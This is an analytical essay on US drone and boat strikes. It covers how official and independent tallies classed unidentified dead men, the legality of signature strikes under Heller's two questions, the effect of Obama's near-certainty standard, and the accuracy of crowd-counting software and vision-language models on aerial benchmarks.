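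It is less clear that classification explains the gap between the Bureau's and ODNI's counts of civilian deaths. The Bureau called the two minimum death tolls, its own 2,753 and ODNI's 2,436, "strikingly similar", and Shoker attributes the difference in civilian deaths to how each side classed men and boys. But the Bureau's minimum total is 317 higher than ODNI's, and its minimum for civilians is 316 higher. If the two had classified the same dead people differently, their totals would have matched. The extra civilians could just as well be people the official count missed. This comparison is rough, because the minimums may come from different reports of the same strike. Still, the totals alone are not enough to conclude that ODNI recorded hundreds of civilians as combatants.

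The names of the dead are better evidence. By July 2016 the Bureau had named 213 civilians killed by drones in Pakistan during Obama's presidency, according to Truthout's *Obama Drone Casualty Numbers a Fraction of Those Recorded by the Bureau*. That is 97 more than the official maximum for all countries combined. A few may have died in 2016, after the official period ended, but Purkiss (2017) puts the Bureau's count for that year at four to six civilians. So the official non-combatant figure omits at least ninety named people whom the Bureau considers civilians. Officials either counted them as combatants or did not count their deaths at all.

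ODNI defends its lower figure by pointing out that its analysts have intercepted communications and informants, so they may know that a man whom journalists call a civilian belonged to an armed group. It adds that militants spread false casualty claims, which local newspapers may repeat. Despite these advantages, ODNI's information had gaps. In January 2015 a drone strike killed two hostages, an American and an Italian, whom long surveillance had failed to detect, as Larry Lewis wrote in War on the Rocks.

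Independent counts of civilian dead can also be too low. An earlier article in The Intercept describes how news agencies reported unidentified dead as "militants", often because unnamed Pakistani officials had called them that. A tracker that relies on those stories may unknowingly repeat the officials' assumption, which makes its figures only partly independent. The figures could be too high or too low.

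### Why the records cannot reveal the error rate

Suppose a strike kills ten men. Four are known fighters, one is a proven civilian, and nobody can identify the other five. If officials count unidentified men as combatants, they record nine combatants and one civilian, so civilians make up 10 percent of the dead. If they count unidentified men as civilians, they record four combatants and six civilians from the same evidence, and the civilian share is 60 percent.

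Let *n* be the number of dead, *c* the number of proven civilians, *u* the number of unidentified people and *q* the fraction of the unidentified who were civilians. The true civilian share is (*c* + *qu*) / *n*. Counting all the unidentified as combatants assumes that *q* is 0, and counting them all as civilians assumes that it is 1. Measuring *q* would require evidence about them from witnesses, documents or a visit to the site.

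If the crew had labelled all ten men as fighters before the attack, a commander might later check the records to see how reliable such labels are. Under the combatant default, the records would show that the crew was right about nine of the men. But nobody knows anything about five of those nine, so the crew may have been right about only four. AOAV calls this "almost self-fulfilling", since officials use the same assumption to choose targets and to judge the results.

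The default also gives agencies an incentive not to investigate. If someone visits the village and finds that three of the five unidentified men were farmers, the recorded civilian share rises from 10 to 40 percent. Real counts have risen in this way. After a US raid in Yemen in January 2017, a general said that between 4 and 12 civilians had died. Internal US estimates later put the number at 16 or more, and researchers who went to the scene found 25, according to Airwars.

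Lewis and Vavrichek found the same problem in Afghanistan, where the military at first counted misidentified civilians as enemies. In July 2008, US aircraft attacked people walking to a wedding in Deh Bala. A spokesman said the strike had harmed only combatants, and the military did not accept that it had harmed civilians until local people had found and identified the bodies. In Farah in May 2009, US troops inspected the sites of nearby strikes but considered the village compounds too dangerous to visit. Senior officers suggested that the Taliban had killed the civilians found there, but a US investigation then confirmed that airstrikes had caused dozens of civilian casualties. After several such cases, US forces inspected more strike sites on the ground. They could rarely do this in Pakistan, where Lewis and Vavrichek think most assessments relied on aerial video.

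Counting every unidentified person as a civilian would not reveal the error rate either, because the legal presumption of civilian status is not an estimate of how many of them are civilians. New America's separate "unknown" class is more informative than counting them all as militants or all as civilians, because readers can use it to calculate a lower and an upper limit for civilian deaths.

### The coalition's claim never to have made this mistake

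The NATO-led coalition in Afghanistan, ISAF, told The Nation that none of the military-age males it had deliberately killed had later turned out to be anything other than insurgents. This claim excluded bystanders killed in attacks on someone else. It also covered only men "later found" to be innocent, so it would be true even if many of the dead were civilians, as long as nobody investigated them.

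It was also untrue as stated. Lewis and Vavrichek describe US forces killing Afghans who appeared to be burying bombs but were actually digging drainage ditches. In February 2010, a night raid in Paktia killed a police chief and a prosecutor who had come out of a house with rifles, and ISAF eventually accepted responsibility. Asked to clarify, a spokesperson said that ISAF did not attack people "because they are of military age". This narrower claim is about the reasons for firing, and it could be true even if many of the men killed were civilians.

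ISAF also decided which allegations of civilian casualties to accept. In 2012 its aircraft bombed and killed eight people in Kapisa province. A general described them as "adult-sized Afghan males", but he also called the deaths of "eight young Afghans" a very sad event, and the press reported that they were children. When The Nation asked about the case, a spokeswoman said that an investigation had found the allegations of civilian casualties "unfounded".

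Prisoners provide a partial check on how many of the dead were civilians, because interrogators can question them. The Nation cites an analysis of US military data by the journalist Gareth Porter, who found that more than 80 percent of the supposed Taliban captured in special operations raids were released within days as innocent civilians. The proportion among the dead may be different, since troops on a raid may detain everyone in a house and work out later who is a fighter. But the finding is a reason not to assume that nearly all the unidentified men killed in similar operations were fighters.

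### Consequences for male civilians

When officials record a dead man as a combatant, they leave him out of the civilian count, and his family may receive neither acknowledgment nor payment. In 2016 Obama ordered agencies to acknowledge civilian deaths and offer payments to relatives, but the order did not cover the families of people the government considered combatants. A former UN human rights official told The Nation that ISAF always regarded dead adult men as insurgents, while families testified that the men were farmers.

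Journalists also had less reason to document the deaths of adult men. Noor Behram, who photographed strike sites in North Waziristan, told the New Yorker that a dead fruit seller's long hair and beard were enough for people to take him for a militant, so Behram concentrated on children. Yet of 711 victims whom the Bureau had named and AOAV could sort by sex and age, 607 were men, 101 were children and three were women. Many of the men may have been fighters, so these figures don't show how many civilians the label kept out of the count.

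## When does behaviour mark a group of unknown people as a target?

The observers who watched the three vehicles at Uruzgan did not know the passengers' names, and judged them by how they travelled, what they seemed to be carrying and which way they were heading. A *signature strike* targets unknown people whose behaviour or setting fits a pattern that the attacker associates with fighters. A *personality strike* targets a particular person, such as Anwar al-Awlaki, the American-born al-Qaeda propagandist whom a US drone killed in Yemen in 2011.

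Geographical Imaginations' *Targeted killings and signature strikes* (2012) dates the practice to early 2008, when President George W. Bush loosened the rules for Pakistan's tribal areas. Until then, US forces had to confirm the identity of a suspected militant leader before attacking. After the change, they could strike a convoy that looked like one carrying al-Qaeda or Taliban leaders on the run, if they judged the risk to civilians to be low. When Barack Obama first heard of such strikes, the CIA's deputy director told him that the agency could see many military-age males "associated with terrorist activity" but did not necessarily know who they were. Obama replied, "That's not good enough for me." He still let the strikes continue in Pakistan, and in April 2012 allowed them in Yemen.

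*'One Hell of a Killing Machine'* (Heller, 2013), one of the first close legal studies of signature strikes, reports that they made up most US drone attacks by then. In *New Article on the Legality of Signature Strikes*, on Opinio Juris, the law professor Kevin Jon Heller cites a Reuters report on 500 "militants" whom drones killed between 2008 and 2010. Only 8 percent of them, about 40 people, were senior enough for the United States to have known their names beforehand. This only partly supports the claim that most attacks were signature strikes, because a strike on one named leader may also kill several unnamed companions.

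### Heller's two questions

The United States defends its strikes abroad as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter. Heller thinks self-defence can excuse a violation of the other country's sovereignty, but not a violation of the victim's right to life. The killing itself must be lawful under the law of armed conflict or, where there is no armed conflict, under human rights law. Heller concludes that human rights law would prohibit most of the signature strikes that the law of armed conflict permits.

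The U.S. government has kept its list of signatures secret. ProPublica's *How does the U.S. mark unidentified men in Pakistan and Yemen* collects what officials told newspapers over several years. Their examples range from people assembling a car bomb to "large groups of armed men". The article also reports a joke inside the government that the CIA took any three men doing jumping jacks for a training camp.

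Heller asked two questions about each of several of these signatures in a lecture that the UCLA International Institute (2013) summarised. The first is whether the behaviour, if it occurred, makes a person a lawful target, and the second is whether the attacker has enough evidence that this person was behaving that way. A strike is lawful only if the answer to both is yes.

Two signatures can justify a strike, within limits that Heller set. Attackers may strike unknown people who are transporting weapons, but simply being armed is not enough, since nearly all men in Yemen are armed. Attackers may also strike a known al-Qaeda compound, but one that mainly serves civilians is a lawful target only while someone is using it for military purposes. The first limit is hard to apply from the air. The Uruzgan crew imagined that the passengers had a mortar, and carrying a real one would have counted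 as transporting weapons.

Whether "facilitating terrorist activity" justifies an attack depends on what the person did. Heller accepted attacks on someone who takes a direct part in the fighting, gathers military intelligence in enemy territory, guides an armed group or supplies ammunition during hostilities. He did not accept attacks on people who recruit, spread propaganda, raise money or give fighters food and lodging, because those activities only help to sustain a war. A man carrying sacks into a house full of fighters could belong to either group, depending on whether the sacks hold ammunition or food.

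Heller rejected three signatures outright:

- military-age men in an area of known terrorist activity
- people who "consort" with known militants
- groups of armed men travelling by truck in areas that al-Qaeda controls

The UCLA International Institute reports a single reason for all three, that they blatantly violate the evidentiary requirement. But better evidence would not help in the case of the military-age men, because a man's age and district do not make him a fighter. That signature seems to fail Heller's first question too. This fits his article, where he writes that some signatures violate the principle of distinction "as a matter of law", while others require evidence that the United States is unlikely to have before an attack.

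Consorting with a fighter does not mark someone as a target, because a fighter's doctor, cousin and landlord all meet him, and video shows the meeting but not the reason for it. Armed men in trucks are the hardest of the three signs to dismiss, because fighters who hold territory move around it in armed groups. But other people still live there, and where most men own a rifle, a truckload of armed men is not necessarily a military unit.

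Better evidence of membership is also hard to get. Signature strikes mostly hit low- and middle-level militants, and Heller said such people seldom justify a long investigation. The most disputed strikes took place in Pakistan's tribal areas and parts of Yemen, where the United States was unlikely to have informants or intercepted calls. Because the law sets no fixed level of certainty, even a government that published its evidence could argue that it had enough.

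### The case for attacking people without knowing their names

Soldiers in an ordinary war rarely know the names of the people they shoot at, and the law does not require them to. If a drone crew watches strangers build a car bomb, learning their names would not strengthen the legal case for a strike, and people might die during the delay. The Heritage Foundation's *Drone Strikes* sets out the official legal position, which rests on an armed conflict with al-Qaeda as well as on self-defence.

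Supporters also argue that the strikes worked. In *A Dangerous Custom*, Byrne (2018) quotes Obama citing a letter found in Osama bin Laden's compound: "We could lose the reserves to enemy's air strikes." Other papers from the compound contained instructions for bin Laden's associates to stay indoors except on cloudy days. In 2011 a US official said that signature strikes had killed twice as many "wanted terrorists" as personality strikes. If that is right, some of the people killed without being identified were people the United States was looking for.

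Heller accepts part of this argument, but the car bomb justifies only strikes on plainly military conduct, not strikes on men who merely live in a particular district. Bin Laden's letter concerns air strikes in general, and the official's comparison includes the wanted people who died but omits everyone who died with them. Byrne accepts that drones are effective but considers signature strikes more prone to error because they rely on circumstances and observed behaviour. She proposes a law to restrict these strikes outside recognised wars.

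HuffPost's *Drone 'Signature Strike' Witness Responds To Obama Speech* describes a strike on a meeting in Pakistan. An official told the New York Times in 2011 that some of the dead were clearly connected to al-Qaeda and that all of them had "acted in a manner consistent with A.Q.-linked militants". The official claimed a connection for only some of the men and labelled the others by their behaviour. That is a weak signature, because elders at a meeting may behave the same way. How much such behaviour proves depends on how many civilians nearby share it. The US ambassador had tried to stop the attack, and by 2013 many officials believed it had been "botched".

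A civilian can also fit the pattern by approaching people who already do. In a US appeals case on FindLaw, a Yemeni family alleged that two relatives, Salem and Waleed, died in a signature strike aimed at three unidentified men. The family claimed that the drone's operators waited to fire until Salem and Waleed had joined the three men.

Knowing a target's name does not remove the problem. In September 2010, the NATO-led coalition in Afghanistan announced that it had killed Muhammad Amin, a Taliban official in Takhar province, and nine other militants. Kate Clark of the Afghanistan Analysts Network found that the man identified as Amin was Zabet Amanullah, the election agent of a parliamentary candidate, and that the other nine were campaign workers. Special forces had been following phones and mapping who called whom. "We were not tracking the names," one source told her, "we were targeting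 the telephones." The coalition insisted that it had killed the right man. Geographical Imaginations uses the case to argue that strikes on named people and signature strikes rest on similar inferences. This weakens the claim that signature strikes are uniquely unreliable, but it does not make them more reliable.

### What "near certainty" required

In May 2013 Obama announced stricter rules for strikes outside declared war zones. Raman, Lushenko and Kreps (2021), in *Double Standards*, list four requirements:

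1. The target poses a continuing and imminent threat to US persons.
2. Capture is not feasible.
3. Officials are nearly certain that they have identified the target.
4. Officials are nearly certain that no civilians will be harmed.

The earlier standard was "reasonable certainty", which allowed some civilian deaths. Raman and colleagues say the new standard moved the burden of proof from a signature of terrorist behaviour to positive identification. Commanders also gave more weight to the collateral damage estimate, and lawyers examined proposed strikes more closely.

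The fourth requirement depends on who counts as a civilian. Officials who presumed that unknown men were combatants could be nearly certain, without learning who the men were, that they would kill no civilians.

Raman and colleagues used the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's records of strikes in Pakistan to measure the effect. The figures below use the midpoints of the Bureau's estimates, and the rates are calculated from the study's totals.

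| Period | Strikes | Civilian deaths | Civilian deaths per strike | All deaths per strike |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before July 2011 | 263 | 607 | 2.3 | 8.6 |
| July 2011 to May 2013 | 106 | 83 | 0.8 | 6.4 |
| After May 2013 | 61 | 7 | 0.1 | 5.5 |

Civilian deaths per strike fell by about 95 percent between the first period and the last, but it is harder to show that the new standard caused the fall. Nobody has published the date when officials began to apply it. Raman and colleagues chose July 2011, almost two years before the speech, partly because of interviews with officials and partly because the casualty figures shift at about that time. Choosing a date when deaths drop makes a statistical test more likely to find a drop there.

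They fitted one trend line to monthly civilian deaths before that date and another to deaths after it, then measured the gap between the lines at that date. The gap was about 12 deaths a month, or 2 per strike. Under their most cautious calculation, the monthly result has a p-value of 0.069, meaning that if there were no real break, a gap at least that large would still appear about 7 percent of the time. Researchers usually want less than 5 percent. With four years of data on each side of the date instead of 22 months, the gap shrank to between 8 and 9 deaths and the p-value rose to 0.144. The average strike killed significantly fewer civilians after July 2011. But the strike-by-strike figures show no significant break at that date, even though officials were supposed to apply the standard to each strike.

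Drone technology was also improving at the time, the CIA had already killed many of the most dangerous leaders, and those who remained may have changed their habits. Raman and colleagues reply that neither the number of strikes nor the number of combatant deaths shows a similar break. They estimate that the standard prevented 320 civilian deaths, but this assumes that later strikes would otherwise have killed as many civilians as Obama's earlier ones. Jameel Jaffer, a legal expert whom they quote, thought the stricter limits had an effect "only at the margins". Given the size of the fall, the standard probably did save lives, but the estimate of 320 is mostly illustrative.

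The study's claim about precision is weaker. Raman and colleagues say strikes came to kill only their intended targets, with precision rising from 69 to 95 percent. They measure precision as the share of the dead whom the Bureau's data do not list as civilians. An unidentified man whom news reports called a militant therefore raises the score. After May 2013 a strike still killed five or six people on average, and the data list nearly all of them as combatants. Either officials had identified almost everyone in each group, or some people died because they were with the target.

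A strike could also meet the near-certainty standard and still kill people whom the camera had missed. The strike that killed two hostages in January 2015 came well after Obama's speech.

### Boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific

*Managing the Terrorism Threat with Drones* (2023) discusses signature strikes in the past tense. Since 2 September 2025, however, the US military has been attacking boats it accuses of carrying drugs, often without knowing who was on board.

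On 30 November 2026 the US military killed six people on a boat in the Caribbean. *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (Inquisitr, 2026) calls this the 73rd disclosed strike and, citing the Associated Press, puts the total killed at 246 or more. *US military strikes on alleged drug vessels have killed at least 249* (Rios, Schmitz and Stiles, 2026) counts three more deaths and 81 destroyed vessels. The pace has slowed. *4 killed in U.S. strike on alleged drug-smuggling boat in Caribbean* (CBS News, 2026) counted 69 strikes by 20 September, so about four followed in the next ten weeks, compared with an average of more than one a week over the whole campaign.

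US Southern Command, which directs the strikes, gave two reasons for the November attack. The vessel was travelling on "established narco-trafficking routes", and "confirmed intelligence" had revealed its "active involvement in narco-trafficking". According to *US Military Kills 6 in Strike on Alleged Drug Boat* (2026), an Associated Press report in Deccan Chronicle, most of the military's statements refer to known smuggling routes. Both of the command's reasons concern the boat, but it called all six of the dead "narco-terrorists", without giving their names or nationalities. None of these accounts attributes the choice of boats to AI.

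KION, a local broadcaster carrying a CNN report, quotes President Trump as initially claiming that the first strike hit "positively identified Tren de Aragua narcoterrorists", meaning members of a Venezuelan gang. But eight weeks later, Representative Sara Jacobs, a Democrat who opposes the strikes, said Pentagon officials had told her in a congressional briefing that they "do not need to positively identify individuals on the vessels". They needed only to show a connection to a designated terrorist organisation or an affiliate, she said in The Intercept's *Trump Administration Admits It Doesn’t Know Who Exactly It’s Killing* (2025). Seven government officials also told The Intercept (2025) that the military had admitted in classified briefings that it did not know exactly whom it was killing.

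The connection could be "as much as three hops away", according to The Week's *Pentagon unable to name boat strike casualties*. In intelligence work, a hop is one link in a chain of contacts. If everyone has fifty contacts, as many as 125,000 people could be three hops from a single gang member. Officials may use further evidence to narrow the group, but they have not said what it is.

Jacobs also said that officials could not hold or try the survivors of one attack because they lacked enough evidence. Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, thought the failure to identify the dead undermined the "narco-terrorist" label. Another possible explanation for the lack of prosecutions is that the government has evidence but will not reveal its sources in court. One official told The Intercept, "If it's not the leader of the cartel, you're not burning your sources." That could explain why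 there were no trials, but not why officials said they did not know who was aboard.

The administration argues that the United States is legally in a non-international armed conflict (a war against an organised armed group rather than a state) with designated terrorist organisations. It also cites the president's powers as commander in chief under Article II of the Constitution and the right of self-defence. The Justice Department has written a classified opinion supporting its position. If there is such a war, US forces may attack members of the enemy group without trying to arrest them first.

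Critics reply that there is no such war. Sarah Harrison, a former Pentagon lawyer, said an armed conflict requires specific facts that do not exist here, so the people on the boats are civilians with a right to due process. Other experts and members of Congress say the strikes are illegal killings because the military may not target suspected criminals who pose no imminent threat of violence. The Pentagon withdrew its lawyers from the October 2025 briefing at the last moment, so its officials could not fully explain the legal basis. *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist* (Ceder, 2026) reports that the dispute continued after the latest strike.

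Even if there were a war, the published criteria would be hard to justify under Heller's two questions. Carrying drugs might raise money for an armed group, but Heller said that financing a group does not make a person a target. The government could answer that the crews belong to the group, which would make them targets whatever their cargo. It would then need evidence that each person is a member, and a connection to an affiliate looks more like the "consorting" that Heller rejected.

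The first strike, on 2 September 2025, capsized a boat, and US forces killed two survivors in a further attack. Politicians also disagreed about what the survivors were doing. In PBS News Hour's *Pentagon leaders brief lawmakers on U.S. boat strikes*, Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, defended every strike that day as "entirely lawful and needful". He said he saw the two men trying to right a boat loaded with drugs so that they could "stay in the fight". Representative Jim Himes, a Democrat, said he saw two people in clear distress who had no means of moving.

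Eleven people were aboard that boat, whereas almost all the later strikes killed between one and four. Turse (2026), in *Top Pentagon Official Admits Boat Strike May Have Killed Victims*, reports that a senior officer on the Joint Staff told a closed briefing that some of the eleven may have been victims of human trafficking. This account comes from unnamed sources. But the Americans watching live video could see the people on the boat clearly, and their number was a reason to doubt the label. A government source who had attended a classified briefing asked, "Why would 11 people be on board a boat carrying drugs?" and added that such a large crew would be a high risk for the cartels.

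## How accurately can software count people seen from the air?

The first boat that US forces attacked carried eleven people in plain view, few enough for anyone watching to count. Groups on land are often harder to count, because people stand in front of one another and walk in and out of the picture. Maven Smart System can largely automate such counts, but the public figures on its accuracy don't cover counting. Most of the evidence comes from civilian researchers, many of whom want to prevent crushes at pilgrimages and stadiums. They test counting software on *benchmarks*, sets of pictures or videos for which the right answers are known. None of the benchmarks below tests counting software that armed forces have fielded.

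### From a picture to a number

Software can count the people in a still picture in four main ways. One is a *box counter*, which is a detector like the one in the roadside scene. It counts the boxes that score above its threshold. Detectors often draw several boxes around the same body, so the software deletes any that overlap heavily with a higher-scoring one. When people stand close together, that step can delete a real person's box and leave that person out of the count.

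A *mask counter* picks out the pixels that belong to each person and counts the separate patches. It can count a half-hidden person whom a detector might miss, but it may merge two people into one patch if they are touching and wearing similar clothes. A *point counter* places a dot on each head, which is often the only part of a person visible from above in a packed crowd.

A *density map* estimates how many people are in each part of a picture without detecting them one by one. To prepare the training pictures, researchers mark each head with a dot and blur the dot into a small smudge whose values add up to 1. A neural network learns to predict these smudges from the picture, and the software adds up all the values to get the count. Twelve people might come out as 11.6. The method suits heads that are only a few pixels wide, but a commander cannot trace an error in the count to particular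 people. Software that labels people by sex or age has to locate each person, so it would first have to find the peaks in the map.

A *tracker* counts people in a video by giving each person an identity number, so that someone who appears in hundreds of frames should be counted only once. It can also count people who leave before others arrive, whom a count from only the fullest frame would miss. The tracker compares the positions and appearance of people in one frame with those in the next. People it can match keep their numbers, and everyone else gets a new one. The count is how many numbers it has issued by the end. A man who walks behind a tree and gets a new number on the other side is counted twice. If a woman leaves just as someone else arrives, and the newcomer is given her number, the count is one too low.

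*Video Individual Counting and Tracking from Moving Drones* (Fan, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to count people without following each one. The software counts everyone in the first frame, then adds only the newcomers in each later frame it samples. If ten people are in view at the start, two walk in and then one more does, the total is 13, however many have left. To identify newcomers, the software compares several points on each head across two frames and treats points with no good match as new. Matching whole people one to one is more fragile, because a wrong pairing deprives someone else of their true match, and the error can spread through the crowd.

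### Measuring the error

*Mean absolute error* (MAE) is the average gap between the software's count *p* and the true count *g*, ignoring direction, or the average of |*p* − *g*|. *Signed bias* is the average of *p* − *g*, which is negative if the software undercounts on average and positive if it overcounts.

Suppose a program counts three groups of ten people as 7, 10 and 13. Its MAE is 2 and its bias is 0. If it had counted 8 each time, its MAE would still be 2 but its bias would be −2. An engineer could correct that steady undercount by adding 2 to every count, but adding a fixed number would not fix the scattered errors.

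Before a strike, it matters whether a count is too high or too low. An undercount leaves people out of the collateral damage estimate, while an overcount can make a group look like a larger force, as happened with the helicopter crews at Uruzgan. Neither error measure shows whether the software counted the right things, so the roadside count that reached twelve only by including bedding and firewood would have an error of zero.

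### Three counters on pilgrimage footage

*HAJJv2-CrowdCount* (AlYabis, AlTuwaim and colleagues, 2026) tested three counting models on video of the Hajj, the annual Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca. Annotators took one frame a second from nine videos and counted the people in each of the 167 frames. YOLO-World draws a box around each person it detects, SAM3Count marks each person's outline with a mask, and APGCC places a point on each head. The team did not train any of the models on Hajj footage and only lowered YOLO-World's threshold, because the default setting discarded detections of many real people in dense frames.

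The overall figures, published in July 2026, cover 148 frames from eight of the videos. The ninth video shows about 1,700 people at a time and would have dominated the average, so the team reported it separately.

| People in the frame | SAM3Count (masks), MAE | YOLO-World (boxes), MAE | APGCC (head points), MAE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 100 | 16.4 | 30.3 | 135.8 |
| 100–300 | 62.1 | 100.2 | 184.3 |
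| 300–1,000 | 308.1 | 304.8 | 114.9 |
| All 148 frames | 70.4 | 92.0 | 152.9 |
| About 1,700 (ninth video) | 1,698.1 | 1,699.1 | 391.7 |

Of the three counters, SAM3Count was the most accurate overall and APGCC the least. In frames with more than 300 people the ranking reversed, and APGCC's error was less than half that of either of the other two. Someone who chose a counter by its overall average would have picked SAM3Count, which does poorly in the densest crowds, where the risk of a crush is greatest.

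The counters also erred in different directions. Over the 148 frames, SAM3Count reported 54 percent of the true total, YOLO-World 28 percent and APGCC 214 percent. These percentages are not recall, because false detections can offset missed people. APGCC's average error of 135.8 in frames with fewer than 100 people must come largely from overcounting, since an undercount in those frames is always less than 100. AlYabis and colleagues also attribute its success in dense frames to overcounting. A counter that marks too many heads will come closer to the true count when a frame is full of people, so APGCC's good result there may overstate its ability to detect them.

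As the crowd grew, the counts from SAM3Count and YOLO-World fell, and in the video with 1,700 people both programs counted almost nobody. The correlation between count and true number was 0.52 for APGCC, −0.64 for YOLO-World and −0.89 for SAM3Count, where 1 means the two rise together in a straight line and −1 means one falls in a straight line as the other rises. SAM3Count can separate most of the pilgrims in a sparse frame, but as they press together, their near-identical white garments merge into fewer, larger patches. YOLO-World detects a person only when most of the body is visible, and a denser crowd hides more bodies. People in the distance are also too small for it to detect.

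This is worse than a consistent undercount. If a counter always found 60 percent of the people, a user could scale its figure up, but a low figure from SAM3Count or YOLO-World might mean either a small crowd or a packed one. AlYabis and colleagues calculated that picking the most accurate of the three counters for each frame would cut the MAE to 44.1. But a user would have to know how dense the crowd was before picking, and the counts from SAM3Count and YOLO-World are misleading about density.

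These models were not tuned for pilgrimage footage, and training them on similar video would probably reduce the errors. Pilgrims dress alike, several of the cameras look almost straight down, and most frames hold far more people than a typical strike target. The true counts are also imperfect. Annotators left out anyone who was heavily hidden, and for three of the nine videos they started from a detector's output and added the people it had missed, which may have made their totals closer to the software's. The exact errors are therefore a poor guide to how software would count a dozen people on a road. Their cause, people hiding one another, is more likely to apply there too, since members of a family huddled together can also block each other from view.

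### Moving cameras, heat and unfamiliar places

Fan and colleagues collected 120 clips filmed from moving drones over shopping streets, squares and tourist sites, and their annotators followed 27,866 people through them. On the test clips, the team's method misjudged the number of different people by 40 on average. The best tracker was off by 117, and another tracker, ByteTrack, by 244. The team's method was off by 18 in clips with fewer than 200 people and by 114 in clips with 600 or more.

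The drones flew about 3 to 20 metres up, and the researchers kept only videos in which they could make out people's heads. They also cropped distant people out of some clips. A military drone with a long lens may get a similar view from much farther away, but if the picture is less clear, the software will have more trouble finding people and matching them between frames.

Drone crews often rely on thermal pictures after dark, but other warm objects in them can look like people. Qian, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Thermal-Only Crowd Counting with Deployment-Time Privacy Protection*, tried to reduce this confusion by estimating how far away each part of the scene is. They passed that estimate through an image generator trained on colour photographs, and their counter used the generator's internal features alongside the thermal picture. They tested it on a collection from Peng, Li and Zhu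 (2020), *RGB-T Crowd Counting from Drone*, which has about 3,600 drone scenes that vary in height, light and crowd density, each with a thermal and a colour picture. The counter was off by an average of 5.65 people per scene, or around 12 percent of the average crowd of about 49. The best earlier method was off by 5.91, even though it also used the colour pictures.

Qian and colleagues also applied a stricter measure, which divides each picture into 64 cells and adds up the errors in all of them. The error then rises from 5.65 to 13.30, because an overcount in one part of the picture can no longer cancel an undercount in another. People near the borders between cells account for some of the increase. The rest probably comes from pictures where the software missed some people but counted other things as people, so the total was nearly right.

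The thermal counter was trained and tested on pictures from the same collection. According to *Granular Ball Guided Stable Latent Domain Discovery for Domain-General Crowd Counting* (2026), most counting models are built on the assumption that new footage will resemble their training data. In *Validated Adaptation for Aerial Crowd Monitoring at Mass Gathering Scale*, AllGhayth, AlOtaibi and AlSubaie (2026) tested a density-map counter on footage that did not. Its mean absolute error was 14.6 people on validation footage, which researchers set aside to check a model during training. The error rose by 48 people on unfamiliar drone scenes, mainly because the counter undercounted dense crowds. The paper's breakdown by crowd density gives larger errors than that, nearly all of them undercounts, so it is more certain that the error rose than by how much.

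AllGhayth and colleagues also tested a weaker version of the counter on images degraded by noise, motion blur, low light or heavy compression. Its error averaged 96 people, ranging from 74 with the mildest degradation to 112 with the worst. Software can partly adapt to such images without being given any true counts. The simplest method recalculates the averages that the network uses to rescale image data. This method and three others reduced the error to between 52 and 58.

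Adaptation can also make counts less accurate. In one run on undamaged footage, every adapted version had an error above 60, against a median of about 35. The loss of accuracy was barely related to how far the footage departed from normal, a measurement the researchers had hoped to use to trigger adaptation automatically. An operator warned that the footage looks unfamiliar would therefore still not know how wrong the count was likely to be.

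### Asking a vision-language model

*Vision-language models*, chatbots that accept pictures, can also count the people in an image when a user asks. The answer may be only a number, with no boxes or dots to show whom the model counted.

*RSLiveBench-UAV* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) tested 30 models on 35,491 questions about drone pictures. The newest models were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. The benchmark has models count vehicles, not people. A count earns 10 points for each of ten error margins it falls within, from 5 to 50 percent in steps of 5. If a picture shows 20 vehicles and the model answers 17, the count is off by 15 percent, falls within eight of the margins and scores 80.

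Astra averaged 57 and Sol 56. A score of 57 would mean an error of roughly 25 percent if every answer were off by the same proportion, but the answers were probably a mix of accurate counts and large errors. InternVL3.5-8B, a small model, scored highest at 67 despite doing far worse than Astra on the benchmark as a whole, so skill at other visual tasks seems to be a poor guide to counting. Some questions covered two pictures of the same place, and the model had to work out which vehicles appeared in both. On those questions, Astra scored 49 and no model scored above 52.

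People are smaller than vehicles and would probably be harder to count from the same height. But Astra may be able to count better than these scores suggest, because Zhou and colleagues ran the OpenAI models at low reasoning effort. Raising the effort to the maximum lifted Astra's score from 57 to 77 on a task about the drone's position relative to a vehicle. They report no such comparison for counting.

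*CountVideoBench* (Chapus, Crispim-Junior and colleagues, 2026) tested models on videos without most of what makes counting difficult. Each of its 2,600 short, generated videos shows between 5 and 50 cubes or spheres of a single colour on a pale background, and the objects stay still while the camera turns. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave exactly the right number in 95 percent of the videos with five objects, but in only 7 percent of those with twenty. Most of its misses were small. Its answers were off by 1.7 objects on average, and 70.5 percent were within 10 percent of the true number. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was exactly right more often than any other model, but only 27.6 percent of the time. On a sample of the videos, people who saw the same ten frames per video as the models were right 90.8 percent of the time.

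The models also gave certain numbers too often or too rarely. LLaVA-Video-7B was right in 95 percent of the videos with twenty objects, but it answered "20" for 716 of the 2,600 videos, and only about 95 of those answers, or 13 percent, were correct. It never answered "40". GPT-5.4 had milder biases, such as answering "39" unusually often and "30" unusually rarely. A user would have little reason to suspect such a bias, because a number like 39 looks like the result of careful counting.

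Reports to commanders often split a count into categories, like the "21 MAMs, no females and two possible children" at Uruzgan. *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on a much simpler version of that task, counting circles, squares and triangles in drawings. The best model was exactly right 60 percent of the time when a drawing contained one kind of shape. With three kinds to count separately, it got 45 percent of the numbers right. Telling the models to count the left half of the picture and then the right half made seven of the eight less accurate. All eight date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better, but the shapes were far easier to tell apart than men, women and children in infrared video.

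### Groups of 5 to 30 people

Most groups in published accounts of strikes are much smaller than a pilgrimage crowd. Eleven people were on the first boat, and a little over thirty were in the vehicles at Uruzgan. None of the crowd benchmarks above gives a separate error for groups of 5 to 30. The smallest category is frames with fewer than 100 people in the Hajj benchmark and clips with fewer than 200 in the moving-drone benchmark. The thermal result is an average over crowds of all sizes.

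The closest result for real people comes from a separate set of street-level videos, filmed by fixed surveillance cameras. Fan and colleagues' method was off by 3.3 people on average in clips with fewer than 50. The steady camera gave it an advantage, and the average includes clips with only a few people as well as some with more than 30.

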